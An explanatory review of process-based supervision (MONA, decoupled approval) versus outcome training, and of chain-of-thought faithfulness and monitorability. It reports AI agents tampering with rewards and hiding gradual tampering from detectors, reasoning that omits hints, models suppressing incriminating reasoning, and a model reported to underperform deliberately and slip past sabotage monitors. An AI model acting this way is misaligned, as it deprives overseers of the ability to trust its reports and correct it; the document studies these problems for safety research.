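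Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button, which she scores 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the agent's next score. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, pressing scores 10 and working scores 1, so it learns to press. Suppose instead that the scoring is decoupled, so the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and that it currently presses half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action it asks about, so working averages 6 and pressing averages 5. The difference of 1 matches the supervisor's real preference, and the agent learns to work.

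This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues admit this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that they raise their own scores in particular. For example, an agent might edit the company handbook to say that managers should approve loose deletion tests.

If the button adds 10 only to the score for pressing it, the average score for pressing is 10 times the probability that the agent actually presses. At the current rate that is 5, while working scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper after all. Working scores higher only if the agent presses less than 10% of the time. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that some guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

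The second assumption is that the supervisor's approval is accurate, so that taking the action she likes best at each step also gives the best long-term result. This rules out the storage reviewer's problem by assumption. If she doesn't know about the archive, decoupling still passes her mistaken score to the agent unchanged. Basing her scores on the reported saving doesn't help either, since B does save more. Decoupling may even make her job harder, because she has to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took.

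The researchers tested the method in a 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's score, and the agent could move the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% |
| One-step approval | 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm |
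| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12%, depending on the algorithm |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% |

Most of the improvement came from optimizing one step at a time, which supports MONA's basic idea. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't look for them. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

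The approval in this experiment came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so it was accurate from the start. In effect, the researchers took the outcome information from a version of the world where tampering was impossible. People who supervise work with consequences they can't observe don't have such a version to learn from.

### An approver trained from examples

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when an approver has to learn from examples. He used MONA's grid, in which an agent can block a camera with one box and then score twice. He did not repeat the full neural-network training, but he confirmed from the original experiment's released data that the agent hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with exact approval.

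He then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moments from the agent's runs. One estimated the probability of the intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

| | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
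| MONA with the best learned approval, Heath's run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring, because the agent rarely pushed even one box into the hole as intended, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained the agent for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run used 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length attempts at the task. With more training, the agent might have learned the intended behavior or started blocking the camera.

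The result also comes from a single four-by-four grid, and Heath ran most configurations only once. He suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them, good or bad, and he doesn't claim to have shown that learned approval is safe.

Even if the run succeeded, the approach would be difficult to apply to other tasks. One of the classifiers had to learn what hacking looks like, and a program can easily recognize a blocked camera in this grid. To train a similar approver for the storage agent, developers would first need examples of deletions they know were harmful, which they would have to get by finding out what happened after earlier deletions.

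### Delayed audits

Suppose the company goes on using MONA but reviews old deletions every year. An audit finds that another team needed a missing archive, and the company retrains its approver to mark down tests that ignore who owns the files. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of correction *patching* and describe it as the usual response to reward hacking today. It requires that:

- somebody can tell that a run went badly
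- developers can correct the reward without making the agent useless
- they can switch off the old agent and replace it
- they can do all this before serious harm occurs

The first and last conditions are hard to meet when consequences appear late. The archive is already gone by the time the auditor arrives, so the audit can protect only other files.

Whether such audits turn MONA back into outcome-based supervision depends partly on what the company does with old runs. If the retrained approver scores only new steps, no step's reward depends on its own consequences. The agent had finished training on January's test long before anyone knew what the test would destroy, so it could not have received more reward by influencing the audit. But if the company rescores January's test using what happened afterwards and trains the agent on it again, the test's reward depends on its own consequences,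 as in ordinary outcome-based training with a long delay.

Repeated audits can push in the same direction even if nobody rescores anything. Suppose each audit covers both kinds of test and moves the approver's scores a tenth of the way toward the reported savings. A starts at 0.8 and drifts toward 0.5, while B starts at 0.6 and drifts toward 1.0. After the fourth audit, B is at 0.74 and A is at 0.70, so new agents trained with MONA start learning to write loose tests. If the audits also count the lost files, A drifts toward 0.5 and B toward 0.3, and A stays ahead however many audits there are.

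The loop therefore slowly rebuilds outcome-based supervision, and it favors whatever the auditors measure. Its slowness still helps, because a yearly audit gives people time to ask why a saving was so large before they change the approver, whereas ordinary training can reinforce a hack after every batch of runs. A company that retrains its approver automatically on audit scores loses most of this advantage.

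Never updating the approver isn't a good solution either. Uesato and colleagues point out that the value of a step depends on what the agent will do next, so approval should ideally change as the agent's policy changes. A rough list of idle files is harmless if the agent asks the owners before deleting anything, but dangerous once it has learned to delete everything on the list. The supervisor has to know how the current agent behaves to keep her forecasts accurate, and she will learn this mostly by watching what it does.

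None of these experiments included repeated audits, so nobody knows how many rounds a company could run before the hacks came back, or how much harm the audits would prevent in the meantime. Both also depend on which problems the auditor hears about. She will hear about the archive only if the team that needed it complains, and she will then have to connect the complaint to a test that an agent wrote many months earlier.

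## What step-by-step approval costs in capability

When approval doesn't depend on what a step led to, an agent can learn only the steps that its supervisor expects to be useful. This rules out harmful plans she doesn't understand, but also good ones. Researchers call the capability that a developer gives up for safety an *alignment tax*. They disagree about how large this tax would be here, which is hard to settle because an agent can do better work and still score worse on the available measure.

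### A good test that the reviewer rejects

Suppose the storage agent can also write a third test for idle files, Test C, which marks a file as idle if the company could rebuild it exactly from data it keeps elsewhere. The agent has inferred from patterns in months of logs which files qualify. The reviewer can't follow the inference, so she gives the test only 0.3. But the inference is right, and deleting the files saves 1.6 and harms nobody.

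The last column of the table subtracts the harm from lost files, which is 0.7 for Test B, as before.

| | Approval | Reported saving | Ordinary training | MONA | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Test B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Test C | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

With ordinary training, the agent learns to write Test C if it tries it often enough. MONA instead trains the agent to write Test A, and rejects both B and C because the reviewer preferred another test.

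How much MONA loses depends on whether you measure the reported saving or the true worth. If the agent can write only A or B, MONA lowers the reported saving by 0.5 but raises the true worth by 0.2. If it can also write C, MONA lowers both by 1.1. A company that sees only the reported saving would see a loss in both cases and couldn't tell whether the true worth had risen or fallen.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because ordinary training maximizes total reward and MONA doesn't. In their loan task, the MONA agent scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, while the ordinary agent scored close to 100%. The designers didn't want the extra 30 points or so, because earning them required using nationality, which they had forbidden.

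A loss of true worth is harder to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that people can't always tell whether a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands is a real discovery or exploits a flaw in the reward. Suppose the agent could write many tests like C, each with an approval of 0.3 and a reported saving of 1.6, and a fraction q of them do harm worth 10. Their average true worth is 1.6 − 10q, compared with 0.5 for Test A, so ordinary training does better if q is below 11%. If the harm is only 2, it does better if q is below 55%.

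The company would have to estimate q without seeing the harm. It should expect q to be higher among the tests that training finds than among tests in general, because deleting files that people still need is an easy way to save more.

### Why Byrnes expects a high cost

Byrnes imagines two companies. One CEO insists on Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, and the other lets the team build the most powerful AI it can. He thinks the first company's AI would be far weaker by the time AI can transform the world, and he doubts that it could get anything significant done. In 2023 he conceded that such supervision might not weaken the systems of the time, which weren't very good at figuring things out, and might even make them more capable.

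Byrnes thinks training an AI through step-by-step approval is stranger than having a manager who insists on understanding her employees' work, though companies may lose some capability that way too. Even an employee who doesn't care about a project knows that he will see his boss next week and that people will answer his emails. Under this training, the AI is more like someone who believes the world will end when he presses "send", after which his boss will judge him on that one email. The email's consequences affect that judgment only if the boss foresees them.

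Byrnes first argues that an auditor lacks the context the AI has built up. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but to see why, the auditor would need to know a lot about the design so far, aerospace engineering, and metallurgy. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the auditor did it herself, unless each audit repeats a substantial part of the work.

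By Byrnes's standard, the audit must also be able, in principle, to pick the email out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals as the only one that advances the project. Otherwise training can't favor the useful email over useless ones that look just as good. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 candidates, approves the one useful email, and rejects 99% of the others. About ten useless emails also pass, so an AI that chose at random among the approved ones would send the useful one about once in eleven tries.

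This standard seems too strict for an agent that starts out as a language model. Such an agent has already learned from human writing what an engineer would be likely to ask, so its choices aren't random. Training also averages over many audits, so the auditor can sometimes miss the best email. A slight but consistent preference can be enough, as it apparently was in MONA's test-writing experiment. These advantages shrink as the agent's knowledge moves beyond what people have written down and what auditors can recognize.

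Byrnes's second argument is about steps taken to gain information. For example, an AI working on a lidar might say it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses and propose buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. She can ask whether she would be unsure in its place, but the AI may have learned the answer earlier in the project, or may have missed something obvious to her. Training therefore favors purchases that look informative to her, which may not be the ones that would resolve the AI's confusion. Byrnes notes that developers could solve this if they could read the AI's uncertainty directly from its internal workings, but he assumes they can't.

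This argument is especially relevant when consequences can't be observed, because asking someone is often the best way to avoid harm. Suppose the storage agent read an old email two hundred steps ago suggesting that somebody uses a certain folder once a year, and it now proposes asking around before deleting the folder. A reviewer who doesn't know about the email thinks the agent is wasting time and gives the step a lower score. Training then makes the agent less likely to ask such questions, and so less able to avoid harm.

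The third argument is that auditors will reject good steps whose reasons they can't follow. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and looked like a blunder. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. Byrnes quotes expert players who said that if they had played as AlphaGo did, "our teachers would slap our wrists."

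Farquhar and colleagues agree that an agent trained with MONA would find a move like Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They add that rewarding the move was safe because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. A storage bill doesn't define a good deletion that way. Move 37 shows that people can miss excellent strategies, but it comes from a task where nobody would need MONA.

Byrnes presents all this tentatively. He worries that his complaints have good answers and that he didn't try hard enough to find them.

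### What perfect approval would achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how well a MONA agent can perform. In both, they treat approval as a forecast of future reward and assume that training finds the highest-scoring action in every situation.

In the first theorem, the supervisor's approval is v\*(s′), the total reward that the best possible policy would expect to collect from s′, the state the step leads to. MONA then chooses the action that maximizes

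rᴵ + v\*(s′)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward. The best policy chooses its actions in exactly this way, by adding what it gets now to what it can expect later if it continues to act perfectly. MONA therefore produces an optimal policy. Training on one step at a time loses nothing, because the supervisor's forecast already includes the value of everything that follows.

The second theorem has weaker assumptions. Here the approval is the total reward that some expert would expect if she took over after the step. MONA chooses the action that would be best if she did everything afterwards. Her own choice is among the options, so switching to the highest-scoring action can't lower the expected total. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent therefore does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match her.

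For example, suppose an experienced administrator would normally write Test A and save 0.5. If she would know how to use Test C's list and would save 1.6 with it, C gets the higher approval and the agent learns a test she would never have thought of. If she would distrust the list, check a few files by hand and save only 0.3, then 0.3 is an accurate forecast for C and the agent learns A. The theorem holds in both cases, but it guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than she would.

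These results show that one-step training doesn't have to produce a weak agent, but they don't address Byrnes's first two arguments. In the mathematics, approval is based on the full state, which includes everything relevant to the decision, and the forecasts have to be exact even in situations that no expert has encountered. Byrnes's auditor, however, doesn't know what the AI has learned during the project or what it is still unsure about. Real approvers can fall far short of the mathematical conditions. In Heath's grid experiment, the best learned approval produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

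Both theorems, however, measure performance by the reward the designer wrote down. If that reward is the reported saving, perfect approval favors Test B over Test A, as a perfect prediction market would. Perfect forecasts of the measured reward therefore remove both MONA's loss of capability and its protection. The guarantee would apply to true worth only if the supervisor could forecast it, which she can't do without knowing about the archive.

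### Helping the supervisor

In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader asked whether a computer-using agent trained with MONA would learn actions that impress its judges but don't accomplish anything. One of the three replied that the supervisor can see the history of the task. If the supervisor carelessly approves a click on the "Menu" link while the agent is booking a restaurant table, she can then approve going back and is unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

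This is a good answer for tasks with short histories and mistakes that are easy to undo. It is less convincing for Byrnes's airplane, where the history might take weeks to read, or for a permanent deletion.

AI-assisted audits could recover more of the lost capability. An assistant could audit Test C by rebuilding twenty files on its list from their sources before anyone deletes anything. If all twenty matched the originals, the reviewer would have good reason to raise her approval above 0.8, and MONA would favor C. The same check on Test B's list might show that nobody could rebuild the archive, so better audits can improve both capability and safety. These audits are compatible with MONA's ban on outcome information because they test a claim about the files and don't depend on what happened after the agent wrote the test.

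Byrnes grants that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the loss of capability but doesn't think they would eliminate it. Audits work best when someone can break the reason for a step into claims people can check. If the only reason is that an enormous calculation favors the step, the supervisor has to either trust the calculation or forgo the step. Farquhar and colleagues think that, for sufficiently superhuman systems, it is probably worthwhile to give up excellent plans that nobody understands. They note that a MONA agent could still surpass people by working faster and at larger scale, or by inventing strategies and explaining why they would work.

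### When there is no outcome to train on

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that outcome training has no advantage over step-by-step approval when nobody can get the outcomes. A developer can't train a system on the results of thirty-year forecasts without waiting thirty years. According to Ought, developers who know how to build only outcome-based systems won't be able to use AI for most of the tasks they care about.

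Ought also thought the competition between process-based and outcome-based systems was somewhat uneven. DeepMind and OpenAI, in its view, had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and their research culture favored outcome-based training even where it worked worse. Ought wanted developers to gain experience with process-based systems early. If advanced AI caused trouble, people would probably want to switch to those systems for the most important uses, but they could do so only if the systems were good enough.

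The reply is strong for tasks with no usable measure of success. But the storage job has an incomplete measure, and ordinary training will usually score higher on it than MONA. Outcome training might also help indirectly. An AI that learned to forecast from thousands of thirty-day results could be better at thirty-year forecasts than one trained on a supervisor's opinions, although nobody could confirm this for a long time.

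### How much a single score can teach

A common argument for scoring each step is that a single score at the end of a long run gives an agent too little to learn from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that this disadvantage is smaller than researchers had assumed, at least in theory.

They consider a set of recorded runs, each H steps long. Under process supervision, the record contains a reward for every step. Under outcome supervision, it contains only the sum. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals, and then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards. Their main theorem bounds the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy. Up to a constant, the error is at most

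H^(3/2) × √(K × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of runs, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. K measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded runs contain that action in that state. If the policy often takes actions that are very rare in the recorded runs, K is very large and the guarantee is useless.

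Suppose a task has ten steps, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the recorded runs contain the right action half the time at every step. For a policy that always acts correctly, K is 2, but only one recorded run in 1,024 gets all ten steps right. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of individual steps is enough to learn from totals. Researchers had thought it would require coverage of entire runs, which made it look much harder.

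The paper concludes that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". These factors can be large. All else equal, a task with ten times as many steps needs a thousand times as many runs for the same guarantee. Coverage would also be a problem for Test C. If only 1% of the recorded runs used it, K would be at least 100 for a policy that always used it.

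The theorem also assumes that the recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards, so both kinds of supervision train toward the same goal, and process supervision only adds detail. MONA's approval can also include information that the total lacks. A reviewer might dislike Test B because she knows that other teams use the storage system, which data on total savings would not show. The result therefore weakens the case for using step labels to learn long tasks, but not for using approval to protect things that the outcome measure omits.

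A second result concerns step rewards derived from rollouts. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward to expect after taking it, and its *advantage* is how much that total exceeds the average for the state. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy work as step rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Ordinary training adds up the step rewards, and since each Q-value already includes later rewards, the sum counts those rewards repeatedly. MONA doesn't add rewards across steps, so its second theorem can safely use the expert's Q-values.

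### What developers have found in practice

The best-known case for training on outcomes is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model. The first version, R1-Zero, earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. No one scored the reasoning itself. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to check its work and try alternative approaches without being taught to.

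DeepSeek also skipped the usual earlier stage of training the model to imitate worked examples, because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Byrnes's third argument is similar, but it concerns needing people's approval rather than imitating them. R1-Zero's success fits DeepSeek's suspicion, but the report doesn't include a matching run with step-by-step approval, so we can't tell how much such approval would have reduced the model's capability.

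DeepSeek's reasons for not scoring the reasoning were more practical. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because it had found that models tend to exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was right, and it concluded that using a model as the judge would inevitably lead to reward hacking.

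These are serious problems for step scoring, and the difficulty of judging steps applies to MONA as well. But DeepSeek was working on tasks where a program could check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek still used learned reward models for more general requests. It introduced their preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

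DeepSeek also found that making the reasoning easier to follow slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company added a reward for sticking to one language. It kept the reward despite the drop in performance because people preferred the result.

By November 2025, DeepSeek had returned to judging reasoning, though not one step at a time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs. A second model checks each whole proof for mistakes, and its judgment of the proof's quality determines the first model's reward. DeepSeek also had a model check the criticisms, since the judge sometimes reported problems that weren't there. The judge and the proof writer improved in turns, and the system performed strongly on competition mathematics.

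This supports Ought's claim in one respect. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so judging the reasoning let DeepSeek train on a task that answer checking couldn't cover. But proofs are mathematics, so a judge can check them using only what is written on the page.

Direct comparisons sometimes favor process rewards even when answers are available. ScalePRM's best policy beat one trained on correct answers by 3.5 points. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found a larger gap when they trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. They compared five rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. The table leaves out two of the three reward mixtures they tried.

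| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% |

The model trained on steps got the most answers right but had the least valid reasoning, with solutions that were often too long and sometimes contradicted themselves. The paper's abstract describes this model's reasoning as more valid, but the paper's figures contradict that. The validity figures cover only 45 problems, so 22% is about ten solutions and 40% is eighteen. The comparison also favors the process reward because the reference solutions gave it information that the outcome reward lacked, and a supervisor judging a new kind of task would have no such solutions.

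None of these projects trained a model one step at a time on forecasts made without outcome information, so they are only indirect evidence of how much capability a model would lose under MONA. The direct evidence comes from small tasks with a reward hack the researchers had built in. In those tasks, MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training but did better at what the researchers wanted. Nobody has reported a similar comparison on long, realistic work that also contains good strategies like Test C.

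The reader who asked about computer use also asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked. The author wouldn't speculate about their decisions, but said that MONA often lowers measured reward and that he saw little serious reward hacking in early 2025. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to see the benefit with a high-quality evaluation that they don't use for training. For the storage agent, that evaluation would have to include the other team's archive. Otherwise, the company would see a saving of 0.5 with MONA and 1.0 without it, and conclude that MONA had made its agent worse.

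## Whether rewarded reasoning still shows how the AI decided

DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unscored mainly because it didn't trust the available scorers. Developers may also leave reasoning unscored because they want to read it to find out why a model acted as it did. Suppose the storage agent writes that it is deleting a folder because nobody has opened it in three years, but it chose the folder for its size. A supervisor who approves that sentence has approved a step that played no part in the decision. Supervisors can shape decisions by judging written steps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the decision.

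### Planting a reason

Researchers can't look up a model's real reason for an answer, so they plant one and see whether the model admits to using it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. They check whether the reasoning in the second run acknowledges the hint.

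The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. A similar test for the storage agent would add a note saying the head of IT wants a certain folder deleted. If the agent deletes the folder only when the note is there, but writes only about file ages, its reasoning has left out the note that changed its decision. Swapping "Welsh" for "English" in the MONA loan applications worked on the same principle.

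In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on two models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not evidence of honesty. Training on outcomes raised the acknowledgment rates a little and then stopped helping. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This last result is the most worrying, because reward hacking is what a supervisor would most like the reasoning to reveal.

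Young repeated the test on twelve newer and older models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the models switched their answers 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

The large apparent improvement since 2025 may partly reflect differences between the studies, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for measuring progress between studies.

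Young also scored the same answers with a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and used a panel of three other models only if it found none.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
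| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint probably shows where much of the disagreement comes from. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion but presents the answer as the model's own conclusion would pass only the phrase search. Sonnet's check is more relevant to a supervisor, who wants to know what the decision was based on.

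Researchers can also edit the reasoning. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. The results varied considerably between tasks.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Reasoning can omit things and still help a supervisor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behavior, such as whether it is deceiving someone. In *CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning while that model was being trained on coding tasks. GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

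*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to show how it decided. First, models often write down their intentions even when they don't have to. Second, a long enough chain of thinking has to pass through the text. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, and information from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language.

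The hint tests mostly measure whether a model usually mentions a hint, because it can use one without writing anything about it. A low faithfulness rate therefore doesn't show that a model could plan an elaborate sabotage without writing out its reasoning. But deleting someone else's archive doesn't take elaborate planning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and the argument from necessity doesn't apply to those.

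### Rewarding reasoning, answers or actions

If a grader scores the written reasoning, training favors whatever reasoning the grader likes. Suppose that in 100 runs the storage agent writes "I checked who owns these files" 50 times, and that it checked in 45 of those runs and in none of the others. The sentence is then good evidence of a check. Now suppose the grader starts rewarding the sentence. After training, the agent writes it in all 100 runs but still checks in only 45, so the sentence no longer helps the supervisor tell which runs included a check.

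Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning reduced its mentions of misbehavior more than it reduced the misbehavior itself.

If the grader sees only the visible answer, the reasoning isn't rewarded directly, but training can still affect it. Korbak and colleagues point out that largely the same weights produce both, so training a model to give presentable answers may also make its reasoning more presentable. In Young's study, about 87.5% of the private reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers mentioned the hint, according to a rough keyword count. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may just reflect the task, which asked for one answer and gave the model little reason to explain itself.

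If reward depends only on actions and their results, the agent gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may include plans that a grader would mark down in an answer. But this kind of reward doesn't keep the reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English, and they warn that a penalty on length could lead a model to leave important steps unwritten.

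In OpenAI's monitorability study, reinforcement learning at the scales then in use didn't appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, and models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model thinking for longer could perform as well as a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it took more computing power to run.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

These differences are the main argument for leaving reasoning out of the reward. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI presented this as current best practice and said it expected the guidelines to evolve.

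Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. Some of OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning of models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it automatically. It showed a draft of its report on the mistake to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, which assessed the report in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, smaller error that also affected Opus 4.6, and an earlier exposure in Opus 4 caused by a miscommunication.

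OpenAI concluded that its mistake probably had little effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and writes that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still worries about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down in exactly those, that would be only about 15 runs in every million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). But the training is so large that this might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals, and the usual monitorability score might not change. The reviewer thinks it plausible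 but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training made the models suppress such concerning statements. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but the company would lose early evidence about the model's goals.

The reviewer also warns against focusing too much on these accidents. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning, and pressure on visible answers has also affected reasoning. Either could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading, so a company can follow the rule perfectly and still learn less from the reasoning than before.

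### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

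The change in control was rapid. In March 2026, OpenAI had published a study with the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test asks a model to alter its reasoning in some specified way and measures how often it succeeds. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these success rates:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
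|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model may be able to control its reasoning without tending to hide things. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

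The decline also appears outside adversarial tests. Astra's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, reports that the model's reasoning also contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved in OpenAI's standard evaluations. This makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret. Astra probably does behave better, since some of the improvement appears in tests of its actions, but a monitor that relies partly on reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the reasoning reveals less.

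Architecture may add to the problem. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. This lets a model do more thinking without writing it down, which weakens the argument from necessity. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

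OpenAI's later statements don't suggest that the decline was a one-off. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain changes in architecture, were better at reasoning silently. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

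This makes OpenAI's earlier finding about reinforcement learning a poor guide to later models. It doesn't directly contradict that finding, because a model may be able to control its reasoning and still not do so.

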